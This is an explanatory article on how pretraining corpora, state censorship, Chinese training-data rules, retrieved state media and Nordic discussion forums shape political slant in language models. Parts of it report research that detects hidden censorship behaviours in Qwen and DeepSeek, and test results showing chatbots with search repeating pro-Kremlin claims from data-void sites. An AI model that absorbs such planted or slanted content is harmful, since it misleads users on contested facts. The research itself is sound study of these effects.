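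The most direct way to isolate the effect of post-training is to compare a finished model with its base model, which has only been through pretraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this for Qwen by adjusting the base model until its internal activity matched the finished model's on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects, but not to questions that are sensitive in China. The same procedure produced no such exception in Llama 2. This suggests that Qwen's post-training changed how it handles these questions, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended the change.

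The same method flagged China-sensitive questions in a DeepSeek base model. If that result is right, some special treatment of these topics can develop during pretraining, perhaps because of what the Chinese text contains or leaves out.

Several stages can combine, as in DeepSeek's later model R1. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its output. An external filter on DeepSeek's own service couldn't produce these effects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that other developers trained R1 further on factual answers to questions it had avoided. These versions refused less and kept their reasoning ability, so later training can remove much of the behaviour.

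### What happens when a model retrieves state media?

With retrieval, a program finds documents related to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. Li and colleagues used their collection of state media articles to test how this affects answers about disputed territories. They put 720 questions about 251 territories to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question asked which country a territory belongs to, in the claimants' languages and in English.

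Li and colleagues calculate three scores. Suppose, for example, that the reference answer for Crimea is Russia because Russia controls it, and that a model answers "Russia" in Russian but "Ukraine" in Ukrainian and English.

- The factuality score checks whether the English answer agrees with a reference list based on Wikipedia. Here it doesn't, so the score is 0.
- The consistency score is the share of language pairs with the same answer. Only Ukrainian and English agree, so the score is one in three.
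- The bias score compares agreement with the reference in the controlling countries' languages and in the other claimants' languages. Crimea counts as a match for the first group and a miss for the second.

Over many territories, the bias score is

$$\Delta=\frac{A_{\text{controlling}}-A_{\text{other}}}{A_{\text{other}}}$$

where *A* is the share of answers that match the reference. If 80% match in the controlling countries' languages and 50% in the others, the bias is 60%.

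The researchers varied which articles the model received. In one version, it received only articles from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian came with articles from Russian outlets. In another, it received articles from all the claimants' outlets. They also tested English-language articles, which are written mainly for foreigners, separately from articles in other languages.

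The bias was greatest when the model was given only one country's English-language articles. For Llama and Command-R it exceeded 100%, meaning that agreement was more than twice as high in the controlling countries' languages. Li and colleagues leave open whether the English articles are more one-sided or the models give English text more weight. Combining all the claimants' outlets made every model more consistent across languages and less biased, but also produced the lowest factuality scores.

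Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised the factuality score in seven of eight settings. Retrieving state media lowered it in eight of sixteen settings, left it about the same in six and raised it in two. This comparison favours Wikipedia because the reference answers also come from Wikipedia. The lower scores show that state media moved the models' answers further from Wikipedia's, which doesn't always make them less accurate. The models are also old, and Li and colleagues say newer ones still need testing.

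### Why do chatbots repeat claims from pro-Kremlin sites?

Commercial chatbots with live search also repeat government claims. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported researchers' findings that chatbots cite Russian outlets under EU sanctions. In October, the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that compiles lists of high-risk websites, published a more detailed test, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The test covered 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

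Both models often repeated a claim without presenting it as true. Among the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, which is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, compared with 20% for Mistral.

These rates don't apply to ordinary questions about the war, because GDI chose data voids, topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. One question was whether Russia had captured Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. According to GDI, this hadn't happened, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report, and a search found mostly Russian state media. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers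 cover only 16 questions.

The Volnoye answers also provide almost no evidence about pretraining. Claude cited reports from July 2026, and the test took place in August, so neither model is likely to have learned the claim in training. Both relied on search results. Search can lead even a model with no slant of its own to give different answers in different languages, because a question in Russian tends to bring up Russian pages.

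Live search also draws on a different mix of sites than pretraining does. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more news sites block OpenAI's training crawler than block the crawler that fetches pages to answer users' questions. A newspaper may therefore be absent from a model's training data but still appear in its search results. Only answers with search switched off can show what the model itself learned.

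GDI tested a remedy by excluding 191 sites from Claude's search. Without the exclusion list, 30 of 34 matched answers drew on results that included these sites, compared with one when the list was applied. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13. Other sites may well have carried the same claims, though the sample is too small to establish that the list has no effect.

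### How can researchers trace a slant to its source?

No single test separates pretraining, post-training and search. Researchers can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. Switch off search and repeat the questions. If the slant disappears, it came from the retrieved pages. If it remains, it comes from the model or from a filter on the developer's service. For an open model, running it on a separate computer rules out the filter.
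2. Ask the same questions in several languages, and include questions about other countries as a control. A slant that appears only in one language, and mainly on its own country's politics, fits the web text better than a general post-training policy does. A slant that is equally strong in every language suggests a decision by the developer, although knowledge can also spread between languages in pretraining.
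3. Test the base model. A slant that already exists there can't come from post-training, unless the developer mixed assistant-style examples into the end of pretraining. Base models often ignore questions, so it is better to compare how probable they find a favourable and an unfavourable ending to the same sentence.
4. Search the pretraining corpus for the wording or claims in the slanted answers. If they are common there, the model could have learned them from that text. To show that it did, researchers must train otherwise identical models with and without the text.

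Commercial developers rarely release base models or pretraining data, so outsiders can usually complete only the first two steps for the most widely used assistants. Waight and colleagues carried out much of the remaining work, but used a different system for each step.

Researchers could carry out all four steps on one open model, Apertus. Its developers release both the base and the finished model, and its training data includes text from FineWeb-2, where Li and colleagues have already counted state media.

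## How do censorship and state data rules change a corpus?

Censorship slants a corpus by removing text. An audit cannot find the source of that slant by searching the corpus, because a search only finds text that is still there.

Suppose the web in some language has 100 pages praising a leader and 100 criticising them, all by private authors. A government that wants 90% of the pages to be favourable can publish 800 more pages of praise or delete 89 of the critical ones.

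| | Favourable pages | Critical pages | Favourable share (%) | State-written pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Flooding | 900 | 100 | 90 | 800 |
| Removal | 100 | 11 | 90 | 0 |

Flooding the corpus with state-written praise would leave the same balance of praise and criticism in the training data as removing criticism. An audit for state text would find 800 pages in the flooded corpus but none in the censored one, so the censored corpus would look as free of interference as the original. The censored corpus is also much smaller, so a model trained on it might make more factual mistakes about the leader as well as describe the leader more favourably.

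Governments both remove text and add it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) points out that they block websites, delete individual messages, add propaganda, and use laws and intimidation to make people censor themselves. The timing of a deletion also affects what a corpus contains. Common Crawl's monthly crawls will probably miss a post that lasts a few hours, but a page they copied before it was deleted stays in the archive.

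Censors can rarely remove a subject from every language. The facts that most models in Frank's experiment had learned could have come from English pages or from Chinese pages published abroad. Removing a subject from one country's web therefore tends to weaken, but not erase, a model's knowledge of it in that country's language.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts ran an early experiment on censored training text, comparing Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a similar encyclopedia run by the Chinese search company Baidu. They did this five years before Eddie Yang and others published the *Nature* study of scripted news.

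China blocked Chinese Wikipedia on and off from its early years and has blocked all of it since May 2015. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. After a 2005 block, people outside China also contributed less, because they had lost much of their audience. Censorship in one country can thus reduce what people elsewhere contribute to a corpus. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive as training text.

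Baidu's online encyclopedia reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register under their real names, whereas Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and lets editors stay anonymous. Baidu's pages on sensitive subjects, such as national leaders and the military, may cite only government outlets such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. Some subjects have no page, including the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests of June 1989 and the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry for Wu'erkaixi, another well-known activist, the site returned an error.

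The experiment used word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers (here, 300). Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Another team had already trained vectors on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, Word2Vec, so apart from some random variation in training, differences between the two sets come from the text.

Yang and Roberts compared ten concepts. For most of them they chose one representative word, such as "election", and took the 50 nearest words in each encyclopedia's vectors. Three native speakers then discarded the unsuitable ones. For historical events and for people whom the party denounces, the researchers simply used names. They scored each word *t* by how much closer it is to a set *A* of positive words than to a set *B* of negative ones:

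$$s(t)=\operatorname{mean}_{p\in A}\cos(t,p)-\operatorname{mean}_{q\in B}\cos(t,q)$$

The comparison uses two vocabularies. One follows the party's propaganda, in which words for stability and prosperity are positive and words for chaos and decline are negative. The other is a general dictionary of Chinese evaluative words. The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike is less favourable to the concept than Wikipedia is. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

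| Concept | Propaganda vocabulary | General vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | -0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | -0.50 | -0.56 |
| Elections | -0.27 | -0.33 |
| Collective action | -0.66 | -0.09 |
| People the party denounces | -0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the party honours | 0.59 | 1.17 |

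Fourteen of the 20 comparisons matched the researchers' predictions (p ≤ 0.05). The differences were largest for the party. Vectors trained on the *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way, so on these subjects an encyclopedia written by its users resembled the party's newspaper.

The results for people the party denounces conflict: Baidu Baike is much less favourable to them when measured with one vocabulary and more favourable with the other. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little text about these people to give their word vectors any firm associations. Two thirds of the 18 people on their list had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Removal seems to have left almost no description of these people, rather than the hostile description that propaganda would have left.

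The method would also miss a name that censors had erased entirely from Baidu Baike, because it can compare only words that both encyclopedias use often enough to have a vector. This requirement excluded six of the chosen words.

### The effect on a headline classifier

Yang and Roberts then tested whether the difference affects an ordinary application, a program that labels news headlines as positive or negative. They labelled about 5,000 general headlines by hand and trained three kinds of classifier on them, once with each encyclopedia's vectors, using the same labels each time. They tested the classifiers on about 12,600 Google News headlines that contained the words for the ten concepts, and left neutral headlines out of the main results.

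Classifiers using Baidu Baike's vectors rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively than those using Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the party honours more positively. For example, a simple classifier labelled "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative with Baidu Baike's vectors and positive with Wikipedia's. Human raters had also labelled it positive. Ratings of headlines about social control and surveillance did not clearly differ, although the vectors themselves had differed on both topics.

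The size of the effect depended on the classifier. The gaps for freedom, democracy and collective action were between a third and a half as large in the most accurate of the three classifiers as in the simplest. A better classifier apparently reduced the effect of the slant in its vectors but did not remove it.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The best classifier labelled 82.8% of headlines correctly with Baidu Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked Baidu Baike and missed the political slant in the classifier's errors.

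The experiment establishes that the choice of corpus changed the model, because nothing else varied. It gives weaker evidence that censorship made the two corpora different. Few people in mainland China use the tools needed to reach Wikipedia, so its writers mostly live elsewhere and may see democracy differently for reasons unrelated to censorship. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of censorship from such differences, and use Wikipedia as the closest available substitute for an uncensored Baidu Baike.

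Yang and Roberts note that Iran, Uzbekistan and Turkey have also censored Wikipedia at times. A block could also reduce the number of people who read and write the Persian, Uzbek or Turkish edition, but the experiment covers only Chinese. Repeating it in another language would require large censored and uncensored corpora on the same subjects, and few languages have a pair like Baidu Baike and Wikipedia.

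### Missing text in large language models

A large language model also learns about a word from the text around it, so missing text should affect the model similarly. But it learns from far more sources than one encyclopedia, so the effect should depend on how censorship has changed the Chinese web as a whole.

The comparison closest to Yang and Roberts's design is between simplified and traditional Chinese, and it showed signs of censorship even in Western models. But text in the two scripts differs in more than censorship. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) tested several models with a question about a yellow, spiky tropical fruit. Qwen-1.5 correctly named the pineapple in simplified Chinese but answered "papaya" in traditional Chinese. GPT-4o was right in both scripts, while Taiwan-LLM, trained mainly on traditional Chinese, was wrong in both.

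A model can answer differently in the two scripts even on uncensored topics such as pineapples, because it knows one script better or because regional vocabulary differs. A comparison of political answers therefore needs harmless questions as a control. If a model does equally well on those in both scripts but still differs on politics, censored text becomes a much better explanation.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, distinguishes hard censorship (a complete refusal) from soft censorship (an evasive or deflecting answer) and finds both. Missing text can't teach a model to refuse, but it could produce answers that look like soft censorship, because a model trained on little text about a subject may give only vague answers.

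Wrong answers are ambiguous in the same way. The Chinese model that misidentified Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist may have been trained on very little text about him. Yet foreign developers can collect the same public Chinese pages, and their models made far fewer such errors in Pan and Xu's test. If missing text caused the errors, Chinese developers probably left some of it out after the crawl, when they chose what to train on.

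Researchers could measure the effect of removal directly by deleting from an open corpus the pages that a censor would delete, then training the same model on the full and reduced versions. None of the studies above did this, and the training experiment by Waight and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of missing criticism from that of sincere support for the government.

### What China requires of training data

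Chinese developers have to consider official standards when they choose training text. The government issued the main one, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the standard applies to anyone who provides a generative AI service in China with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities".

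According to ChinaTalk, the standard largely repeats a technical document from February 2024 but has a higher status. That document, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), defines training data as all data used directly to train a model, including in pretraining. The requirements therefore cover bulk web text as well as the sample conversations used in post-training.

The best-known requirement limits illegal or inappropriate content to 5% of each source. Under a draft from October 2023, developers had to blacklist any source that exceeded this limit, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says the current standard includes a 5% threshold for training data and 31 categories of risk.

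A limit on how much illegal content a source may contain removes much more than the offending pages. If one in ten articles on a Chinese news site abroad criticises the party, and a developer classifies those articles as illegal content, the developer has to drop the whole site, including its football results. Sites that already censor themselves pass easily, so the rule raises the share of censored sites in the corpus.

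Another standard deals specifically with the data used in pretraining and later training. CSET translated a draft of it from March 2024 as CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). The draft sets out a procedure for pretraining data:

1. The developer records where each document came from, which for a web page means its address. Text in any one language must come from several sources.
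2. The developer screens the data for 29 kinds of risky content, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and a weekly update.
3. The developer takes measures to make the model less likely to produce such content, including adequately filtering out the documents flagged in the screening.
4. An evaluator draws at least 4,000 random samples for people to check, and has software check at least 10% of all the data. At least 96% of the samples checked by people and 98% of those checked by software must be free of risky content.

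The 29 risks include many that developers elsewhere also try to avoid, such as pornography, discrimination and violations of privacy. Others are political, such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity, or "harms the image of the state". The draft puts these political risks in a group of eight and requires at least 200 keywords for each risk in the group.

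The pass rates allow more flagged text than they seem to. In a corpus the size of the Chinese part of CulturaX, software would have to check about 19 million documents and could flag 379,000 of them without the corpus failing. Human reviewers could flag 160 of their 4,000 samples. Political criticism may well make up a smaller share of Chinese web text than these limits allow, so a corpus could keep all of it and still pass. The political effect therefore comes mainly from the filtering in step 3 and the rule on sources, and depends on how strictly a developer applies them.

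Keyword screening could also remove a subject along with the criticism. A word list can't distinguish a page that supports a protest from one that condemns it, so filtering by keywords alone would delete even the government's own account of the protest. Classifiers and manual checks can limit this, which may be why the draft requires both in addition to keyword screening.

The written rules are a poor guide to what developers do. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the current standard is officially a recommendation, but it may not be optional in practice, since the 2024 document was also meant as a reference for authorities judging a service's safety. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, because China's AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The government issued the final pretraining data standard in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a full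 public copy by that November, so the final numbers may differ from the draft's.

These rules make it harder to find the source of a slant in Chinese models, because any political screening of the web text also affects the base model. Such screening could help explain why a DeepSeek base model already treated questions that are sensitive in China differently, although nobody outside the company knows what its developers removed.

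### The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus

The state also supplies text. On 15 September 2026, the Cyber Security Association of China released version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), a *People's Daily* article on the portal NetEase (网易), reports that the association built it with the national computer emergency response centre, under the guidance of China's cyberspace administration. Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Basic AI Corpus* reports that the association announced the series' first batch of text in December 2023.

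The association's announcement, which the technology site IT Home (IT之家) relays in *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), also lists Baidu, the speech technology company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu among the partners. The corpus holds 120 gigabytes. Users can download or request the data after registering and verifying their identity.

The announcement describes a batch of new "high-quality trusted data" that went through strict and careful processing, but it doesn't list the sources or define "trusted". The translator Cowhig, whose *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (2026) drew attention to the release in English, guesses that the corpus draws on books, magazines and government documents, and that ideologically suspect material may have been left out.

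There is a good practical case for such a corpus. Chinese is a small part of Common Crawl, and raw web pages contain a lot of advertising and boilerplate. The best evidence that selection helps comes from *CCI3.0-HQ*, a different project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Wang, Zhang and colleagues filtered a large Chinese web collection down to 500 gigabytes in two stages. They then trained small models (half a billion parameters) from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the filtered text did better on ten benchmarks than one trained on the unfiltered collection.

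That result supports careful filtering in general, but it doesn't show that the association's corpus works equally well or that political screening contributes to the gain. A filter that removes spam and broken pages but keeps political criticism could produce the same improvement.

The project's text may be politically narrower because of who selects it and where it comes from. The cyberspace administration, which guided the project, also helps regulate generative AI. Baidu and Zhihu operate under Chinese censorship, so anything they contribute from their own sites has probably passed through it. Some related projects state their political aim openly, including a group that calls itself an alliance for a corpus of "mainstream values". 人民网's *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026), an article by the *People's Daily*'s website about the group's working meeting, describes training text as the fuel of large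 models and its safety as shaping AI's character.

The corpus is small, which limits how much it could influence a model on its own. If its 120 gigabytes are all plain text, they contain roughly 40 billion Chinese characters, which would be about 1 percent of a training run on several trillion tokens. BAAI's newest collection has 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages, about 43 times as much, according to the *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation*. Developers can give a small corpus more influence by repeating it or saving it for the end of training.

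The corpus's political effect also depends on what it replaces. If a developer adds it to their other training text, the overall balance of opinion hardly changes. A developer worried about the 5% limit might instead use the approved text to replace web sources that are risky to keep. The corpus would make those sources easier to drop, because the developer would still have enough Chinese text.

The announcement includes no model results on language ability or politics. To measure both, researchers could train one model on text from the corpus and another on an equal amount of Chinese text from a filtered web collection, then test both on the same language benchmarks and the questions about China that Waight and colleagues used. Training a third model on the same web collection after political screening would show whether screening improves a model's Chinese or only changes its answers about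 politics.

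## What do discussion forums bring into a model?

Ordinary people also write a large part of a country's web, much of it on discussion forums. In a language with a few million speakers, a single forum can supply more of a training corpus's text than all its news sources combined. A model trained on that corpus then learns much of its informal language, and many everyday opinions, from what the forum's users write and its moderators allow.

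### How one forum comes to weigh so much

Fewer than six million people speak Finnish natively. For *FinGPT*, Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues (2023) gathered Finnish text from eleven sources to train a family of models. One source was the archive of Suomi24, Finland's largest social networking site, which held 95 million comments and 5 billion words from 2001 to 2020. After cleaning, the archive made up 9.9% of the characters in the corpus, while the archives of the public broadcaster Yle and the Finnish News Agency together made up less than 2%.

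The developers counted the news archives twice and Wikipedia three times, which lowered Suomi24's share to 8.9%. They trained the models on 300 billion tokens drawn from a corpus of 38 billion, so each Suomi24 comment appeared in training about eight times.

The most important Danish forum for language models is Heste-nettet ("the horse net"), a site for horse owners. It has been in use since 1997, and its users debate a wide range of everyday topics, according to the *Dataset Card for Hestenettet*. *The Danish Gigaword Corpus* (Derczynski, Baglini and colleagues, 2021) presents a free collection of about a billion words. Heste-nettet supplies 228.9 million of them, or 21.9%, more than any other single source, including the official database of Danish law. According to Sketch Engine's *DAGW*, forum text makes up 21.5% of a version of the corpus without tweets. All of that forum text is from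 Heste-nettet.

News makes up only 40 million words, and three quarters of it is heavily altered. To include national newspapers in the corpus, the builders had to agree to shuffle sentences and replace rare words with others of similar frequency. In their example, a sentence about sardines in the fridge becomes one about divorce cases in the insurance company. A model can learn grammar from such text, but hardly anything about a newspaper's view of events. The remaining 10 million words are regional television news, and Heste-nettet has almost 23 times as much text as that.

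Copyright is a large part of the reason. Talking Points Memo's *back to one of my hobbyhorses*, which relays a Bloomberg report, explains that strict copyright covers most of the Danish web. Laws and government records are free to use but too formal to show a model how people really write. Heste-nettet's text is informal and free to use.

*Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) is a larger Danish corpus of 4.8 billion tokens, built only from openly licensed sources. It leaves out the tweets, so Heste-nettet is its only social media source. The added text reduced the forum's share to about 8%, but Heste-nettet still has over six times as many tokens as the news sources combined. The forum would matter far less in a corpus made from Common Crawl. The Danish part of FineWeb-2, for example, has about 26 billion tokens, so Heste-nettet would be only about 1.5% of it even if every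 post were included.

Sweden has a much larger forum, Flashback, which opened in 1996. Norlund and Stenbom (2021), in *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, say it is arguably the country's biggest single source of general conversational text. *Flashback* (2025), a dataset from the Swedish language data archive Språkbanken, has 856 million tokens from the forum's Society section alone. That is more than three times the size of Heste-nettet in the Danish Gigaword Corpus.

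In the Nordic Pile, the corpus by Öhman and colleagues, Flashback and the family forum Familjeliv together supply about a fifth of the Swedish text. Conversational text, mainly from forums, makes up 20.9% of the corpus's Swedish but only 2.2% of its Danish and 0.4% of its Norwegian. These differences more likely reflect which forums the team could download or scrape than how much people in each country discuss things online.

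| Corpus | Forum | Amount of text | Share of the language's text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT's Finnish corpus | Suomi24 | 20.6 billion characters | 9.9 |
| Danish Gigaword | Heste-nettet | 228.9 million words | 21.9 |
| Danish Dynaword | Heste-nettet | 389 million tokens | 8.1 |
| Nordic Pile, Swedish part | Flashback | 33.75 gigabytes | 10.7 |
| Nordic Pile, Swedish part | Familjeliv | 29.48 gigabytes | 9.4 |

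### Forums also arrive through ordinary crawling

Web crawlers collect forum text along with everything else, even when corpus builders don't add forums on purpose. Luukkonen and colleagues used a classifier to sort the pages in their three Finnish web crawls by type of text, and found that discussion made up 15% of one crawl, the Finnish Internet Parsebank, and 7% of each of the other two. The Parsebank may have more forum pages because its builders also ran their own crawl from a list of Finnish addresses.

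If these percentages also hold for characters, the crawls add about 14 billion characters of discussion to the 21 billion from Suomi24 and Reddit. Discussion would then be about a sixth of the whole Finnish corpus. Some of this text may be repeated, because the team removed duplicates within each source but not between sources. A Suomi24 thread could appear in the forum's archive and in all three crawls.

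A developer who uses only Common Crawl therefore still trains on forums, but doesn't know which ones or how much text each supplies. The classifier identifies the type of page, not the site, so the Finnish figures don't show whether one forum also dominates the crawled discussions.

### How users, moderators and anonymity shape the text

Derczynski and colleagues labelled the sources in the Danish Gigaword Corpus by the socioeconomic status of their writers or speakers. They classed the writers of laws and speakers in parliament as high status, and users of the forum Heste-nettet as mixed. Apart from film subtitles and tweets, the forum is the corpus's main source of informal Danish. A forum thread about a new school policy, for example, contains parents' opinions in the words they would use with each other, whereas a news article reports the policy and quotes a minister.

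The users of one forum are not a cross-section of the country. Horse owners are presumably more likely than other Danes to live in the countryside, and a parents' forum has few pensioners. If a model learns everyday opinion mostly from one such forum, it may treat its users' views as typical of the country.

Moderators decide which posts stay online long enough for a crawler to copy them. The model may never be trained on insults against an ethnic group if moderators delete them quickly. If the insults stay up, the model learns them as a normal way to continue a thread about, say, crime. State censorship also removes text before crawlers arrive, but a forum's owner sets its rules, and users who dislike them can write elsewhere.

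Flashback is loosely moderated in this sense. Norlund and Stenbom note that it covers ordinary subjects such as computers, sport and science, but that the Swedish public also knows it as a place to talk anonymously about drugs, prostitution and conspiracy theories. Its moderators still close duplicate threads, so often that a model trained on the forum kept producing their notices, and the researchers had to ban words such as "mod" from its output.

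Corpus builders can moderate forum text a second time, as the Finnish team did with a toxicity filter. Öhman and colleagues chose not to remove controversial content from the Nordic Pile, because removing it would limit a model's uses. Their quality filters and deduplication removed about a tenth of Flashback's text. The forum's own rules therefore largely determined which opinions remained in the corpus.

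Anonymity lets people write about an addiction or a crime that they would never discuss under their own names, so a model can learn things that newspapers rarely print. It also lets them insult others without harming their own reputations. Even when a forum shows who is writing, the corpus may not. Derczynski and colleagues removed all user information from social media text to protect privacy, so a model trained on it can't be used to determine whether a hundred similar posts came from a hundred people or from one very active user.

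A forum's layout also affects how often a post appears in the training text. Flashback shows the posts in a thread one after another, so users often quote the post they are answering. Norlund and Stenbom kept these quotes, so a post that ten people quote in full appears eleven times. Provocative posts probably attract the most replies, which would give them extra weight. Deduplication doesn't correct this if it only compares whole threads.

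Unlike scripted state news, a forum usually contains arguments for more than one side. If half the posts in a thread attack a policy and half defend it, a model can learn how both sides argue without its answers shifting toward either. Forum text should shift a model's politics mainly when one side writes more, or when moderators delete more of the other side's posts. The amount of forum text in a corpus therefore doesn't show whether it shifts the model's politics, or in which direction.

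### A model trained on all of Flashback

Norlund and Stenbom trained Flashback-GPT, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, on a complete and unfiltered copy of the forum. To test whether it could take part in discussions, they chose 120 threads that were not in the training data, from 12 of the forum's main sections, and kept the first two or three posts of each. They then made a second version of each thread, with the last post written by the model. Six people rated the threads. Each version received three ratings, and nobody saw both versions of the same thread.

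| Majority judgement of the last post | Written by the model (%) | Written by a user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that a machine wrote it | 68 | 95 |
| Adds information to the discussion | 48 | 83 |
| Both | 46 | 83 |

The model could often pass for a forum user, but it contributed something useful less than half the time. The raters remarked that its posts were short and direct, and less opinionated than those of real users. This might be partly because the researchers had looked for a generation setting between short, empty answers and long, incoherent ones.

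The model did worse than its average in the three most popular sections, Society, Politics, and Culture & media, which supply 41% of its training text. This could be chance, because the test included so few threads from each section. Norlund and Stenbom call the test a pilot study and didn't measure the model's political leaning or its hostility towards any group. They warn that the forum is known to contain toxic content, and they planned to make the model available so that others could study its biases.

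Developers have continued to use Flashback for Swedish models. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2024), a Swedish benchmark, includes two models made partly from versions trained on the forum. The developer of one merged a version of Llama 3 trained further on Flashback with an English version deliberately made "uncensored". The benchmark's description warns that the merged model can give unethical answers. The uncensored English version could be the source of these answers, so the warning is weak evidence of the forum's effect.

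### Does partisan forum text change a model's politics?

The best causal evidence is still the English-language experiment with RoBERTa and GPT-2 in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Feng and colleagues used six collections of text of about the same size, three of them from Reddit. One Reddit collection came from communities that earlier researchers had listed as left-leaning, one from communities they had listed as right-leaning, and one from communities that don't discuss politics. The team removed text that a classifier flagged as possible hate speech, so the experiment tests the effect of partisan text that is mostly free of open hatred.

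RoBERTa fills in missing words and doesn't write answers. To measure its political leaning, the researchers gave it each of the Political Compass's 62 statements, followed by a sentence with a gap for a word such as "agree" or "disagree". They compared the total probability RoBERTa gave to words of agreement with the total it gave to words of disagreement. A difference of more than 0.3 counted as strong agreement or disagreement.

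Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest reported shift came from the left-leaning Reddit communities, which moved RoBERTa's social score six points, from 2.97 on the conservative side to -3.03 on the liberal side. The paper gives an average change of only 1.60 for Reddit text, probably because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. If so, the average understates how far a single partisan forum can move a model.

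Most of the other shifts were small. Training RoBERTa on a larger amount of partisan text and for longer did not push it to the ends of the scale. Text from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 usually moved the models further from the centre than older text did, so a forum's effect can also depend on when people wrote the posts. A corpus that covers two decades, such as Suomi24's, mixes calmer and more polarised periods.

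Feng and colleagues also tested whether the shifts affect a practical task. They trained each version of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples. Overall accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless examples, hardly changed. It was 88.74% for the original model, 88.78% after left-leaning Reddit text and 88.34% after right-leaning Reddit text. The differences were larger for hate speech against particular groups, some of which are shown in the table. Higher scores are better.

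| Target of the hate speech | After left-leaning Reddit text | After right-leaning Reddit text |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.84 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 89.96 | 88.43 |
| Women | 87.42 | 86.03 |
| Men | 86.20 | 83.69 |
| Christians | 87.65 | 87.65 |
| White people | 85.13 | 86.86 |

The paper concludes that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. For the Reddit versions, the right-leaning advantage holds for hate speech against white people but not against men. The gaps are only one to three points. Still, a forum using such a detector would protect some users slightly better than others because of the politics of the detector's training text.

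It is uncertain how far these results apply to a national forum. Reddit users gather in political communities by opinion, so each collection was mostly one-sided, while a general forum like Suomi24 mixes people with different views. As in the experiment with scripted news, the added text also came last in training, which exaggerates its influence. The Political Compass focuses on Western debates, so it could miss a shift on an issue that matters mainly in one country.

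Later work has linked the politics of newer models to their training text, but not to forums. Ceron and colleagues showed that models' stances correlate with those in their mostly English pretraining data. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports an experiment in which copies of Qwen3-8B were trained on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. The experiment then measured how readily each copy adopted the positions of users with different political profiles during a conversation.

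The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to users on the left. The Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. Only the training text differed between the two copies, so the result supports the earlier finding that political text can change a model's behaviour. But encyclopedia articles are written in a single voice and have little in common with forum threads, where people argue.

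### Harmful completions in nine Scandinavian models

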